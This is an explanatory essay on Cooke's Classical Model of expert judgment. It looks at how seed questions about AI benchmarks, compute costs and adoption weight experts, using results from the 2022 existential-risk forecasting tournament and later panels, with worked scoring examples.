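# Matching AI seed questions to the expertise they test

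## How seed questions turn an expert's answers into a weight

Structured expert judgment is a family of methods for putting numbers on questions that data and models cannot settle. An analyst recruits a panel, asks each member for estimates with a stated uncertainty, and combines the answers by a rule fixed in advance. The nuclear safety community developed much of this practice, and analysts have since used it to study volcanoes, public health, invasive species and investment banking. It could also be used to study the future of AI, though the people who know about chips, software testing and labour markets are mostly different people.

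The simplest way to combine a panel's answers is to weight every expert equally. The Classical Model, which Roger Cooke and two colleagues first proposed in 1988, instead weights experts by their performance on seed questions, also called calibration questions. The analyst knows the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the experts do not. Each expert's performance determines how much weight her answers get on the target questions, which are the reason for the study and whose answers nobody yet knows.

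TU Delft OpenCourseWare's *Questions of interest and calibration questions* explains that analysts ask experts questions they already know the answers to because only these allow an objective evaluation of the expert. The usual alternative is to trust credentials, which guarantee little. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reviewed 33 applications of the Classical Model from 2006 to March 2015. Of about 320 established experts, only 87 had an accuracy score above 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis, and about a third scored below 0.0001.

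### From three numbers to an accuracy score

For each question the expert usually states three quantiles, at 5%, 50% and 95%. She sees a 5% chance that the truth lies below the first, a 50% chance that it lies below the second, and a 5% chance that it lies above the third. Suppose the question is what percentage of a published set of mathematics problems the best AI model will solve by the end of the year, and she answers 40, 55 and 70. These answers divide the possible results into four bins: below 40, 40 to 55, 55 to 70, and above 70. If her probabilities are right, over many such questions the truth should fall in the four bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If the figure turns out to be 62, the analyst adds one to the count for the 55 to 70 bin.

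After N seeds the analyst has four observed shares, written s, to compare with the four nominal shares, written p. The mismatch between them is

2N × Σ s log(s/p)

where the logarithm is natural, the sum runs over the four bins, and an empty bin contributes nothing. The statistic is zero when observed and nominal shares agree and grows as they part. For an expert whose probabilities are right, and with many seeds that are independent of one another, it follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom (four bins, less one because the shares must add up to one). Her statistical accuracy is the p-value: the probability that an expert with exactly the right probabilities would show a mismatch at least this large through luck. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

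If five of an expert's ten seeds landed in one middle bin and five in the other, each middle share is 0.5, and the statistic is 2 × 10 × (0.5 log(0.5/0.45) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.45)), or about 2.1. A chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2.1 about 55% of the time, so her score is 0.55.

That may seem a poor return for catching every answer. But a 90% range ought to miss one answer in ten, so ten catches out of ten hint, very weakly, that her ranges were wider than they needed to be. The formula gives the following for her and for four other ways in which ten seeds might fall:

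| Below 5% | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% | Statistic | Accuracy score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

Hanea and Nane (2021) point out in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that an expert can score at most 0.83 with ten seeds, and that a score of 1 needs at least twenty. They also construct two experts who give the same 5% and 95% quantiles on all ten seeds and differ in only four medians. The expert whose four medians equal the true values scores 0.39 and the other scores 0.83, because a true value equal to the median counts in the bin below it.

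Hanea and Nane conclude that anyone above roughly 0.05 may count as well calibrated and that finer differences mean little. They also note that with ten seeds, the true distribution of the statistic is still quite far from chi-squared. Using only a count of misses, Colson and Cooke calculate that an expert with correct 90% ranges would miss four or more answers in ten with a probability of only 0.01, whereas the expert in the table with four misses scores 0.10. The two tests measure somewhat different things, but the tenfold gap is also a reason to treat these scores as rough grades.

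### Information, and the weight itself

An expert could do well on accuracy by giving very wide ranges. The information score is there to tell her apart from someone who is as accurate and more definite. For each question the analyst takes the smallest interval that holds every expert's quantiles (and, on a seed, the true answer) and extends it by 10% at each end. This is the background range. An even spread of probability over it stands for knowing nothing in particular, and the expert's information on that question is

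Σ p log(p/r)

where r is the fraction of the background range that each of her bins covers. Her overall score is the average over the questions. Where answers span more than about four orders of magnitude, as estimates of computing power easily might, Hanea and Nane advise an even spread on a logarithmic scale.

On a background range from 0 to 100, narrowing an expert's quantiles from 30, 50 and 70 to 40, 50 and 60 raises her information score from 0.55 to about 1.1. Widely spread quantiles can score as high. In Hanea and Nane's other example, quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 also score about 1.1, because the expert puts 45% of her probability between 15 and 17. The background range depends on the other experts' answers, so an expert's information score can change when somebody else joins the panel.

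An expert's performance weight is proportional to her accuracy times her information, and is zero if her accuracy falls below a cut-off. To choose the cut-off, the analyst tries each expert's accuracy in turn. Each time, he combines the answers of the experts who remain and scores the combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert. He keeps the cut-off that gives the combination the highest product of accuracy and information.

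Accuracy affects the product far more than information does. *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke and Goossens, 1999) reports that with five experts and twenty seeds, accuracy typically varies over four orders of magnitude, while information seldom varies by more than a factor of three. In an invented example, a generalist gives wide ranges and has an information score of 0.55, and her ten seeds fall 1, 4, 4, 1 across the four intervals. A specialist gives much tighter ranges and has three times the information score (1.65), but his seeds fall 2, 3, 3, 2. The products are 0.83 × 0.55 = 0.46 for her and 0.10 × 1.65 = 0.17 for him, so the generalist gets 73% of the weight before any cut-off.

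Real panels can be far more lopsided. Colson and Cooke describe a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes of North America in which nine experts answered thirteen seeds, and their accuracy ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion. Only two experts kept any weight. The weighted combination had an accuracy of 0.928, against 0.044 for equal weights, and its 90% ranges were also narrower. This comparison favors the weighted combination, though, because the analysts scored it on the same seeds they had used to set the weights. The same caution applies to a larger tally by Hanea and Nane. In 63 studies with at least ten seeds, they found the weighted combination clearly more accurate than equal weights in about half, hard to distinguish from equal weights in 41%, and less accurate in 8%.

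Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into the difference between accuracy scores of 0.39 and 0.83, yet if two experts with these scores have equal information scores, the first gets less than half the weight of the second. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, notes that both the weights and the cut-off depend on the numerical scores, not only on their ranking. Cooke and Goossens defend the product of accuracy and information by arguing that, in the long run, an expert gets her highest expected weight by stating what she really believes. Critics whom Calleo cites dispute that the accuracy score is a proper scoring rule, meaning one with this property. They also object that the weights are sensitive to the analyst's choice of seeds.

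### Past and forecast seeds, field and adjacent seeds

Cooke and Goossens sort seeds by time and by subject. A seed about the past already has a true value when the expert answers, though she does not know it. A forecast seed does not have one yet, but the analyst can score a short-range forecast if its outcome is known before the study closes. When sorted by subject, a field seed falls within the expert's specialty, and an adjacent seed comes from a neighbouring specialty in which she can still make an educated guess.

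In what they call a crude evaluation, they rank field forecasts first, field questions about the past and adjacent forecasts tied for second, and adjacent questions about the past last. They advise against using any almanac questions, such as the population of a foreign city, because experts do no better on them than the general public.

A question about the past can work as a forecast if its answer has not yet been published. Hanea and Nane recommend field forecasts and give the example of a panel that meets in November 2019 to estimate what share of European children went unvaccinated from 2015 to 2018, with the official report due that December. By Cooke and Goossens's definition, this is a question about the past. It works as a forecast only because, in this example, that report is the sole source. The Great Lakes seeds were similar. They covered catches, fishing days and spending for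 2006, which government agencies published after the experts had answered.

For AI the distinction has some bite. A company may run its new model on a benchmark weeks before it publishes the result. In that interval the result is a fair seed for an academic economist and a memory test for the company's own staff. A true forecast seed mostly avoids this. It costs the analyst a wait, and it examines people on the next few months when the targets may lie a decade off. (In a Dutch weather study that Cooke and Goossens report, forecasters were much better calibrated up to twelve hours ahead than beyond.)

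Subject is trickier still because, as Cooke and Goossens remark, a seed will often be a field question for one expert and an adjacent one for another. This is a nuisance on a panel of atmospheric physicists, but it is true of nearly every seed the analyst could write for a panel that mixes software testers, chip analysts and economists.

### Three kinds of AI seed

Benchmark questions ask how well AI systems will do on a fixed set of tasks. The mathematics question above, for example, asks what percentage of the problems the best model will solve by 31 December. The answer can depend on the harness, meaning the software and settings used to run the model on the test, so a usable seed question has to specify either the harness or whose published figure will count.

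Compute and hardware questions are about the physical means of building AI. One example is how many megawatts of power the largest AI data centre will be able to draw at the end of next year.

Price and adoption questions concern what AI costs and who uses it. For example, a question could ask what percentage of firms in a given country will report using AI in the next round of an official business survey.

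One hypothesis is that experts will do best on seed questions from their own field. People who run evaluations know how benchmarks behave and which harnesses raise a model's score, hardware analysts follow construction and chip deliveries, and economists know how slowly firms change and how much a survey's wording matters. But the scoring rule gives a reason to doubt this hypothesis. Accuracy measures whether an expert's stated probabilities fit the outcomes, so someone who knows little can score well by giving wide ranges, as the invented generalist did. Cooke and Goossens say that a poor score does not show a lack of substantive knowledge, and they attribute it to unfamiliarity with stating uncertainty as probabilities. If the seeds mostly measure that familiarity, the kind of seed may matter less than one would think, and the best scorer on benchmark questions could simply be the panel's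 most practised forecaster.

The outcomes of AI seeds also tend to be correlated. One unexpectedly strong model can push ten benchmark results above an expert's medians at once, but the chi-squared comparison assumes that the seeds are independent. In Calleo's simulations, positive dependence caused the standard score to reject up to 68% of well-calibrated experts as badly calibrated, at a level meant to reject 5%. His remedy starts from the effective number of seeds, which is the number of independent questions that would provide as much evidence as the correlated ones. In three social-science studies, he estimated that sets of 18 to 21 seeds had an effective number of 11 to 13, although his conclusions about individual experts changed with how he modelled the dependence.

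The simplest version of his correction replaces N in the statistic with the effective number. If the invented pair's ten seeds carry only as much evidence as five, the generalist's accuracy rises from 0.83 to 0.93 and the specialist's from 0.10 to 0.37, though their answers are the same. The products become 0.51 and 0.62, so the specialist now leads with 55% of the weight.

### The matching problem

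An expert's score shows skill on the seed questions, but the analyst applies the resulting weight to other questions. Every use of the Classical Model therefore assumes that skill on the seed questions is a guide to skill on the others. For adjacent seeds about the past, Cooke and Goossens concede that there was "no direct proof" of this when they wrote. The experiments since then need a separate discussion.

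Suppose a study of AI has eight seed questions on benchmarks and two on adoption, and one of its targets is the share of firms that will have replaced a whole department with AI by 2035. An economist's weight on that target then comes mostly from how she did on benchmarks, so the method assumes that skill on benchmark questions carries over to adoption. Item weights, a refinement of the method, recompute each expert's weight for every question, but this does little to help because only the information score changes. The accuracy score, which dominates the product of the two, stays the same.

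To let accuracy differ by subject, the analyst needs a separately scored seed set for each specialty, with that set's weights used only on targets in the same specialty. Hanea and Nane similarly advise analysts to consider separate panels for separate sub-disciplines if resources allow, because nobody yet knows how well experts extrapolate to neighbouring fields. Cooke and Goossens want at least ten seeds for each subfield, preferably more, so three kinds of AI seed require at least thirty, and more if benchmark results are correlated. When thirty seeds are split evenly three ways, each score depends on only ten, and a couple of misses can remove most of an expert's weight.

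Some target questions also span more than one specialty. The department question depends on what the models can do, whether there are enough chips to run them, and what firms will pay. An analyst with three separate sets of weights would still have to decide which set to use for this question, and no seed score can settle that. The choice also affects whether reviewers accept the weights. Colson and Cooke warn that reviewers will reject them if they doubt that the seeds indicate ability on the targets.

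## Benchmark questions: the 2022 existential-risk tournament and later AI panels

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, allows a first check on the idea that benchmark questions favour people who work on AI. Its 169 participants estimated the threats to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and also forecast many shorter-range quantities. Eighty were superforecasters, meaning generalists with a documented record of accurate short-range forecasts, and 89 were experts of various kinds. They worked through four stages, with incentives both to forecast accurately and to write arguments that would improve other people's forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group had materially changed the other's views after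 four months of discussion. Because their forecasts stayed apart, the two groups are easier to compare.

The tournament was not a Classical Model study, but any of its questions can serve as a seed in retrospect once the outcome is in. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises a 2025 accuracy report on the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved. Four of them asked about AI performance on tests. MATH is a set of contest mathematics problems, MMLU a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level, and QuALITY a reading test on long passages. The fourth question asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The groups had given these probabilities to what then happened:

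| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. In every row, the experts gave the outcome at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did.

### A different ranking from the full set

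Over all 38 questions this lead disappears. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, and superforecasters did about as well as experts answering within their own field. (Educated members of the public, who answered separately, scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.)

The climate questions help explain why. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In both AI and climate, the specialists expected more technical progress than the generalists did. This helped their accuracy on AI, which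 advanced quickly, but hurt it on green technology.

Judged on the four AI questions alone, the experts would therefore have come out well ahead, while on these two climate questions alone the superforecasters would have come out ahead. The AI experts may well have understood their field better. But if specialists tend to expect a lot from their own field, seed questions drawn from a period of fast progress will reward that tendency whether or not it reflects understanding. Some seed questions therefore need to cover developments that might fall short of expectations.

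Two very simple algorithms also did well. One assumed that nothing would change and the other extended the current trend, and individual forecasters failed to beat either. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Its summary does not break the result down by subject, so the algorithms may have done worse on the AI items. But trend extrapolation is easy to add to a panel as an extra "expert", and a specialist who cannot beat it on benchmark seeds has given little evidence of forecasting skill.

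Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, over five times the gap between the groups, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend. Participants' short-range accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-run risks. This suggests that weighting participants by their accuracy on these 38 questions would have barely changed the tournament's answers about 2100, except by chance.

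### Who counted as a domain expert

In the accuracy comparison, "domain experts" are experts answering questions in their own field, so on the four AI questions the term should mean AI specialists. Other publications from the same tournament use "expert" more loosely. Hadshar explains in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* that so few AI specialists answered the questions about training cost and efficiency that the "expert" figures pool everyone who was not a superforecaster, and that about a third of those people came from unrelated fields. A reader comparing the two publications could easily assume that "expert" refers to the same group in both.

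The specialists' lead on benchmarks does not seem to come from such pooling. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that AI domain experts in particular predicted somewhat earlier dates than other participants for certain AI capabilities. But "AI specialist" is still a broad category that can include people who build models, study their risks or test them, and the published averages do not separate these groups.

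### What the Classical Model would make of the four questions

If we treat each group as one expert, and each probability in the table as the chance of a result at least that good (or, for the Olympiad, at least that early), the true MATH score lies at about the 79th percentile of the experts' forecast and the 91st percentile of the superforecasters'. Both fall in the same bin, between the median and the 95% quantile. The true MMLU and QuALITY scores also fall in that bin for both groups. So the Classical Model gives the groups the same accuracy score on these three benchmarks, 0.19, although the experts had given the outcomes more than twice the probability that the superforecasters had.

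Only the Olympiad question separates the two groups. The superforecasters gave the outcome a 2.3% chance, which puts it outside their 90% range, while the experts' 8.6% leaves it just inside. With this fourth question included, the experts' accuracy is 0.60 and the superforecasters' is 0.10. If their information scores were equal, the experts' share of the weight would rise from half to 86%. Four seeds are far too few for a real study, and these are group averages rather than individual forecasts, but it is still uncomfortable that one contest could shift the weights so much.

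The 0.60 is also odd because the experts underestimated AI on all four questions. They still scored that well because three of the questions ask how high a result will be and the fourth asks how soon. When AI advances faster than forecast, the true value falls above the median on a "how high" question and below it on a "how soon" question, so a consistent lean is scored as if the errors were balanced. For example, an expert with ten seeds might always moderately underestimate the pace of AI. If five of her questions ask for scores and five ask for dates, the bins fill 0, 5, 5, 0 and her accuracy is 0.55. If all ten ask for scores, the bins fill 0, 0, 10, 0 and her accuracy is 0.001. An analyst can avoid this by reversing the order of the bins on every date question before counting. The counts will then reveal a consistent lean, though allowing for correlation between the seeds becomes more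 important.

### Later questions on time horizons and hard coding problems

The Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others. Two of its benchmark questions show how hard it is to learn anything about these groups from a single question.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, that asked people to forecast the longest 80% time horizon an AI model would reach by the end of the year. This measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of software task, counted in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes with 80% success. The record when the survey began was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters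 and 3 among the public.

These medians are nearly the same, and they all look slow. Growth from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December implies a doubling about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported a similar rate for the whole period since 2019, but a doubling time of only 89 days since 2024 (both for 50% success). In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon, which would turn 1.5 hours into about 6 by the end of December. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

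The year is not over, so nobody has a score yet. Scores will depend less on the medians than on how high each person's 95% quantile is. They will also depend on METR's method. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), METR corrected the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which is more than the difference between the highest and lowest of the three group medians.

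The 2022 order reversed on a related question. Superforecasters expected a model to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2037. The panel's superforecasters may have learned from earlier misses, or they may be different people. Either way, seed sets from 2022 and 2026 could favour different groups.

The other question used LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In a survey from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Because the question counts the best score, the answer for 2026 will be at least 33%. The Institute concludes that the median expert is substantially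 underestimating progress.

According to a reader's comment beneath the article, the set had only 15 problems. The commenter wrote that the four leading models had each solved one, but not all the same one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, a third of the set. By this count, each problem is worth 6.7 percentage points, and the experts' 14% amounts to about two problems.

With so few problems, luck matters. A model that has a 20% chance on each of 15 problems will solve five or more about one time in six. If five such models try, the chance that the best one solves at least five is nearly 60%. Real models' results are correlated and the problems differ in difficulty, so this figure is only a rough guide. But anyone who knew the size of the set and that only the best score counted had good reason to forecast well above 14%, even without any special view about AI progress.

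### What a benchmark question tests

Knowledge of the field can therefore mean several things, the simplest of which is knowing the current record. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had commissioned forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores, compared several groups in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). In the first stage of the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. Around the time these forecasts were due, a model called Minerva raised the record from 7% to 50%. Steinhardt says the AI experts may have done better simply because they heard about Minerva in time.

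That would be an advantage in following the news. The analyst can easily remove it by giving every participant the record to date and its history before they answer. If the specialists' lead then disappears, a weight based on that lead would have had little to do with their judgement about 2035.

A forecaster who knows the record must still decide how wide a range to give. For the 2024 MATH score, Steinhardt and the tournament's AI experts had almost identical medians, 80.7% and 80%, but his 95% quantile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. At the time, the crowd forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave a 7% chance of a score above his 95% quantile and about a 15% chance of one above theirs. Steinhardt attributes the difference mainly to having practised calibration more. He was judging his own work, and comparing it with another forecast before the outcome was known. Still, the difference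 is what one would expect if a benchmark seed question partly tests familiarity with probabilities.

How the analyst asks for forecasts also matters. From hallway conversations, Steinhardt had thought that AI experts underestimated progress even more than generalists did. But when experts made formal forecasts with a little money at stake, they were more accurate than the superforecasters. He suspects that the extra effort explains some of this, and that experts who volunteer forecasts are also more likely to be right.

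A forecaster could be right about what AI can do and still miss because of a benchmark's scoring rules. The best eligible MATH result in June 2023 was 69.6%. A method in the same research added about ten points, but it did not count because it used training data that the rules excluded. Soon afterwards, another group reported 84.3% with a version of GPT-4 that could run code. Commenters on Steinhardt's post disagreed over whether that should count. One pointed to an earlier ruling against calculators, and another found no such restriction in the question's text. People who build or run tests are more likely to ask about such rules, which is perhaps their most plausible advantage.

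### The harness can matter more than the model

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 3 September 2026) reports two scores for the model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments that people can solve completely. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI-designed features for managing the model's working context. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.16% in July, by the foundation's count. Changing the harness therefore added 37 points to GPT-6 Astra's score, more than the 33-point gap between the two models.

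Suppose a seed question had asked for Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 and an expert had answered 45, 60 and 80, with 60 as her median and 80 as her 95% quantile. The true score is just above her median with the Standard harness, but far above her 95% quantile with the other. The same answer would therefore count as a miss only with the second harness.

Naming the harness in the question fixes the ambiguity, but the question then no longer tests whether forecasters know how much a good harness adds. That knowledge is useful if the target is what AI systems will do in ordinary workplaces, where firms surround a model with whatever software helps it, but it is mostly a distraction if the target is a comparison between models. An analyst interested in workplace use could ask for both scores as separate seeds and see who anticipates the gap. He should not count them as independent evidence, because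 the same model produces both scores.

### Insiders who already know the answer

One commenter on Steinhardt's post had taken part in the 2022 tournament but skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did. GPT-4's score of 86.4% did not settle the question, which asked about the record in 2024. But because a record can only rise, anyone who knew the score in advance knew the answer could not be lower.

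One leaked answer can more than double an expert's weight. The invented specialist of the previous section had ten seeds that fell 2, 3, 3, 2, an information score of 1.65, and 27% of the weight against a generalist's 73%. Suppose one of his two misses on the high side is replaced by a question whose answer, 86.4, he has seen at work, and he states 86.3, 86.4 and 86.5. On a background range from 0 to 100, his information on that question is about 5.3, which raises his average to about 2.0. His accuracy rises from 0.10 to 0.31 because he has one fewer miss. His share of the weight rises from 27% to 58%, though he has shown no more forecasting skill than before.

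Another commenter on the post argued that a prediction market should welcome inside information because it improves the forecasts, and someone replied that employees and early testers have a duty to keep such results secret. Whether to allow inside information is a real dispute for markets, but seed questions are different because the analyst will have the answer anyway and wants to know only how the expert reasons without it. An insider cannot easily pretend not to know the answer, and if she widens her range to be fair, the score measures how well she pretends.

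Withdrawing from the question, as the tournament participant did, is honest, but it leaves that expert with fewer seeds than the others, and the accuracy score is more lenient when there are fewer. Dropping the question for the whole panel keeps the number of seeds equal. Better still, the analyst can commission a new test of models that are already public, on problems nobody has run them on, and collect the forecasts before the test begins, so that the answer doesn't yet exist when the experts make their forecasts.

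### The comparison nobody has made

None of these studies isolates people who design or run benchmarks for a living. The tournament compares AI specialists with superforecasters, and the later surveys group specialists from many occupations together as "experts". The details about task sets, calculators and harnesses make it plausible that benchmark seeds favour evaluation insiders, but there is no direct evidence for this.

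A direct test would put the same seed questions about benchmarks, hardware and adoption to evaluators, AI researchers who do not run evaluations, hardware analysts, economists and superforecasters. All of them would first get the same briefing on current records, rules and harnesses. If evaluators scored best on every kind of question, they would just be good forecasters or well practised at giving ranges. The hypothesis would be supported only if their advantage were larger on benchmark questions than on the others. With ten or more seeds of each kind, spread over several model releases so that no single surprise decides the result, the study would be modest compared with the 2022 tournament, which asked 172 questions.

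## Compute and hardware questions: forecasting the cost of the largest training run

The 2022 tournament also had two questions about compute, the computing power used to build AI. In one, forecasters estimated how much developers would spend on compute in the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. In the other, they estimated the lowest price, in 2021 dollars, of one gigaFLOPS (a billion arithmetic operations a second) on a widely used processor by the same date. The spending answer depends heavily on what AI companies keep secret and on how an estimator defines cost, although both questions look like ones for a hardware analyst.

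The superforecasters' final median for spending was $35 million, and the medians of their 5% and 95% quantiles were $10 million and $70 million. The experts' final median was $60 million. Hadshar notes that the expert figures on these questions come from 14 to 19 people, of whom only five to seven were AI specialists. Pooling specialists with other experts can hide what the specialists think. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports forecasts of whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The median probability was 1% among superforecasters, 3% among all experts, and 9% among the five AI specialists.

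### What the largest run may have cost

The Forecasting Research Institute's accuracy summary gives no outcome for either compute question. Under the tournament's rules, a panel of experts would settle the spending question if no authoritative source existed, which would make it an awkward seed question.

The best estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development. It has published two estimates of the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2022, $43 million and $50 million. It estimated the cost of the largest run of 2023 at $61 million by extending the GPT-4 figure along the past trend. Hadshar points out that if the $50 million figure is right, the superforecasters' $35 million was already substantially too low when the tournament closed in October 2022.

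In Hadshar's comparison, the experts' median matches Epoch AI's figure of $60 million, but the experts were forecasting 2024 and Epoch AI's figure is for 2023. Epoch AI assumed that spending would grow by between 34% and 91% a year, which would raise $61 million in 2023 to between $82 million and $117 million in 2024. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models* found faster growth, about 2.6-fold a year, which would give nearly $160 million. These are extrapolations, not records of actual spending, but all of them are above both groups' medians and above the superforecasters' 95% quantile.

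### Why the forecasts were low

Several teams wrote that training costs had stayed near $10 million for some years. One pointed out that GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model, had cost only $4.6 million. Others noted that technology companies were cutting budgets or that researchers thought it unwise to run an experiment for more than a few months.

Some teams argued that developers were running out of text to train on, so models would stay small and use less compute. One predicted that GPT-4 would not be much larger than Chinchilla, which DeepMind had trained earlier that year. But the number of operations in a training run grows with both the amount of text and the size of the model, so a small model can still be expensive to train.

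Teams also expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to hold spending down. Both lower the cost of a run of a given size, but a developer who can buy more computing for each dollar may choose a bigger run and spend more in total. Forecasting spending from a fall in chip prices requires knowing how developers will respond, which is more a question about companies and competition than about chips.

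The price question went wrong for a simpler reason, which was bad data. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* converts the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024 into about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of what a dollar bought was already above the top of their 90% range, 1.5 × 10¹⁸. One team admitted that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data. It explained that many forecasters had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article that the question's own description referred them to, so they forecast future prices worse than those already available.

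Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had modelled when the compute for transformative AI would become affordable, put the 2025 figure at 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, more than five times the superforecasters' median. Hadshar attributes most of this gap to differing definitions. The tournament asked for a chip's retail price on release, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that big companies get, which she thought made computing two to three times cheaper. That still leaves a factor of about two or three unexplained, some of which may be due to the faulty data.

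If that question had been a seed, forecasters' scores would have depended partly on whether they noticed that a web page was out of date. A hardware analyst probably would have noticed, but so would anyone given a current price list with the question.

### Scoring before or after discussion

The two groups' spending forecasts converged during the tournament. For 2030, and probably for 2024, the experts started much higher than the superforecasters and lowered their forecasts after discussion. The superforecasters raised theirs by a smaller amount. Spending has turned out higher than either group expected, so the experts' revisions seem to have made their forecasts less accurate.

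Some of the experts' move away from a better answer may have come from talking to one another rather than to superforecasters. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone and then joined groups made up only of experts or only of superforecasters.

Discussion can change a Classical Model score considerably. Suppose an expert's private 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the cost of the largest run are $30 million, $90 million and $300 million. Her colleagues say that costs have been flat for years, and she lowers her quantiles to $20 million, $60 million and $90 million. If the answer is $100 million, it falls just above her original median but outside her revised 90% range. The second score partly reflects her colleagues' arguments and her willingness to accept them.

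Analysts comparing professions should therefore score the private answers. The choice is harder when setting weights. If the analyst scores private answers on the seed questions but combines post-discussion answers on the target questions, the weights reflect each expert's individual skill, while the answers being combined also reflect the discussion. One solution is to collect private and post-discussion answers to both the seed and target questions, and to apply each set of weights only to answers given at the same stage.

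### Building the cost from its parts

A forecaster who wants to do better than adding something to last year's figure can build the cost of a run from four inputs:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can do per second under ideal conditions, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed it achieves in training. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. This example assumes a run of about GPT-4's size, with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a peak speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, 35% utilisation, and a price of $1 to $2 per chip-hour. Each chip then does about 1.09 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so the run takes about 51 million chip-hours and costs $51 million to $102 million.

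All four inputs are assumptions, but each can be checked against something. The Metaculus question *Maximum compute used in AI training* resolved for one date at 321,000 petaFLOPS-days, or about 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is somewhat above the assumed number. The peak speed is that of Nvidia's A100 chip in 16-bit arithmetic. Cotra assumed a utilisation of about one third in 2020 and thought two years later that it had risen to perhaps 50%, so 35% is near the low end. For price, she started from about $1 an hour for an older Nvidia chip and then judged that big companies paid a half or a third of that, so the assumed range of $1 to $2 may be too high for the largest buyers.

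Changing one assumption at a time gives the following:

| Change | Chip-hours | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 51 million | $51–102 million |
| 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations | 71 million | $71–141 million |
| 50% utilisation | 36 million | $36–71 million |
| Peak speed doubled, as with 8-bit arithmetic | 25 million | $25–51 million |
| Hourly price halved | 51 million | $25–51 million |

At 50% utilisation and $1 an hour, the run costs $36 million, almost exactly the superforecasters' median. At 35% and $2 an hour, it costs $102 million. Two people could agree on which chips a company used and how many operations it performed, and their cost estimates could still differ by a factor of nearly three.

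For someone forecasting two years ahead, the number of operations is probably the hardest input. The Metaculus question also resolved at 31,700 petaFLOPS-days for another date, which must have been earlier because a maximum can only rise. The largest run therefore grew tenfold between the two dates. No other change in the table alters the cost by more than a factor of two. A chip engineer could get the peak speed and utilisation exactly right and still badly misjudge the cost because she did not foresee how large a run somebody would pay for.

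### How an estimator defines cost

The hourly price also depends on the accounting method. If a developer owns its chips, an estimator can either spread the purchase price over the chips' working life and add the energy bill, or multiply the chip-hours by what a cloud company would have charged. Epoch AI found that the cloud method gives estimates about twice as high on average, and considers them too high for many leading models because their developers often own the hardware.

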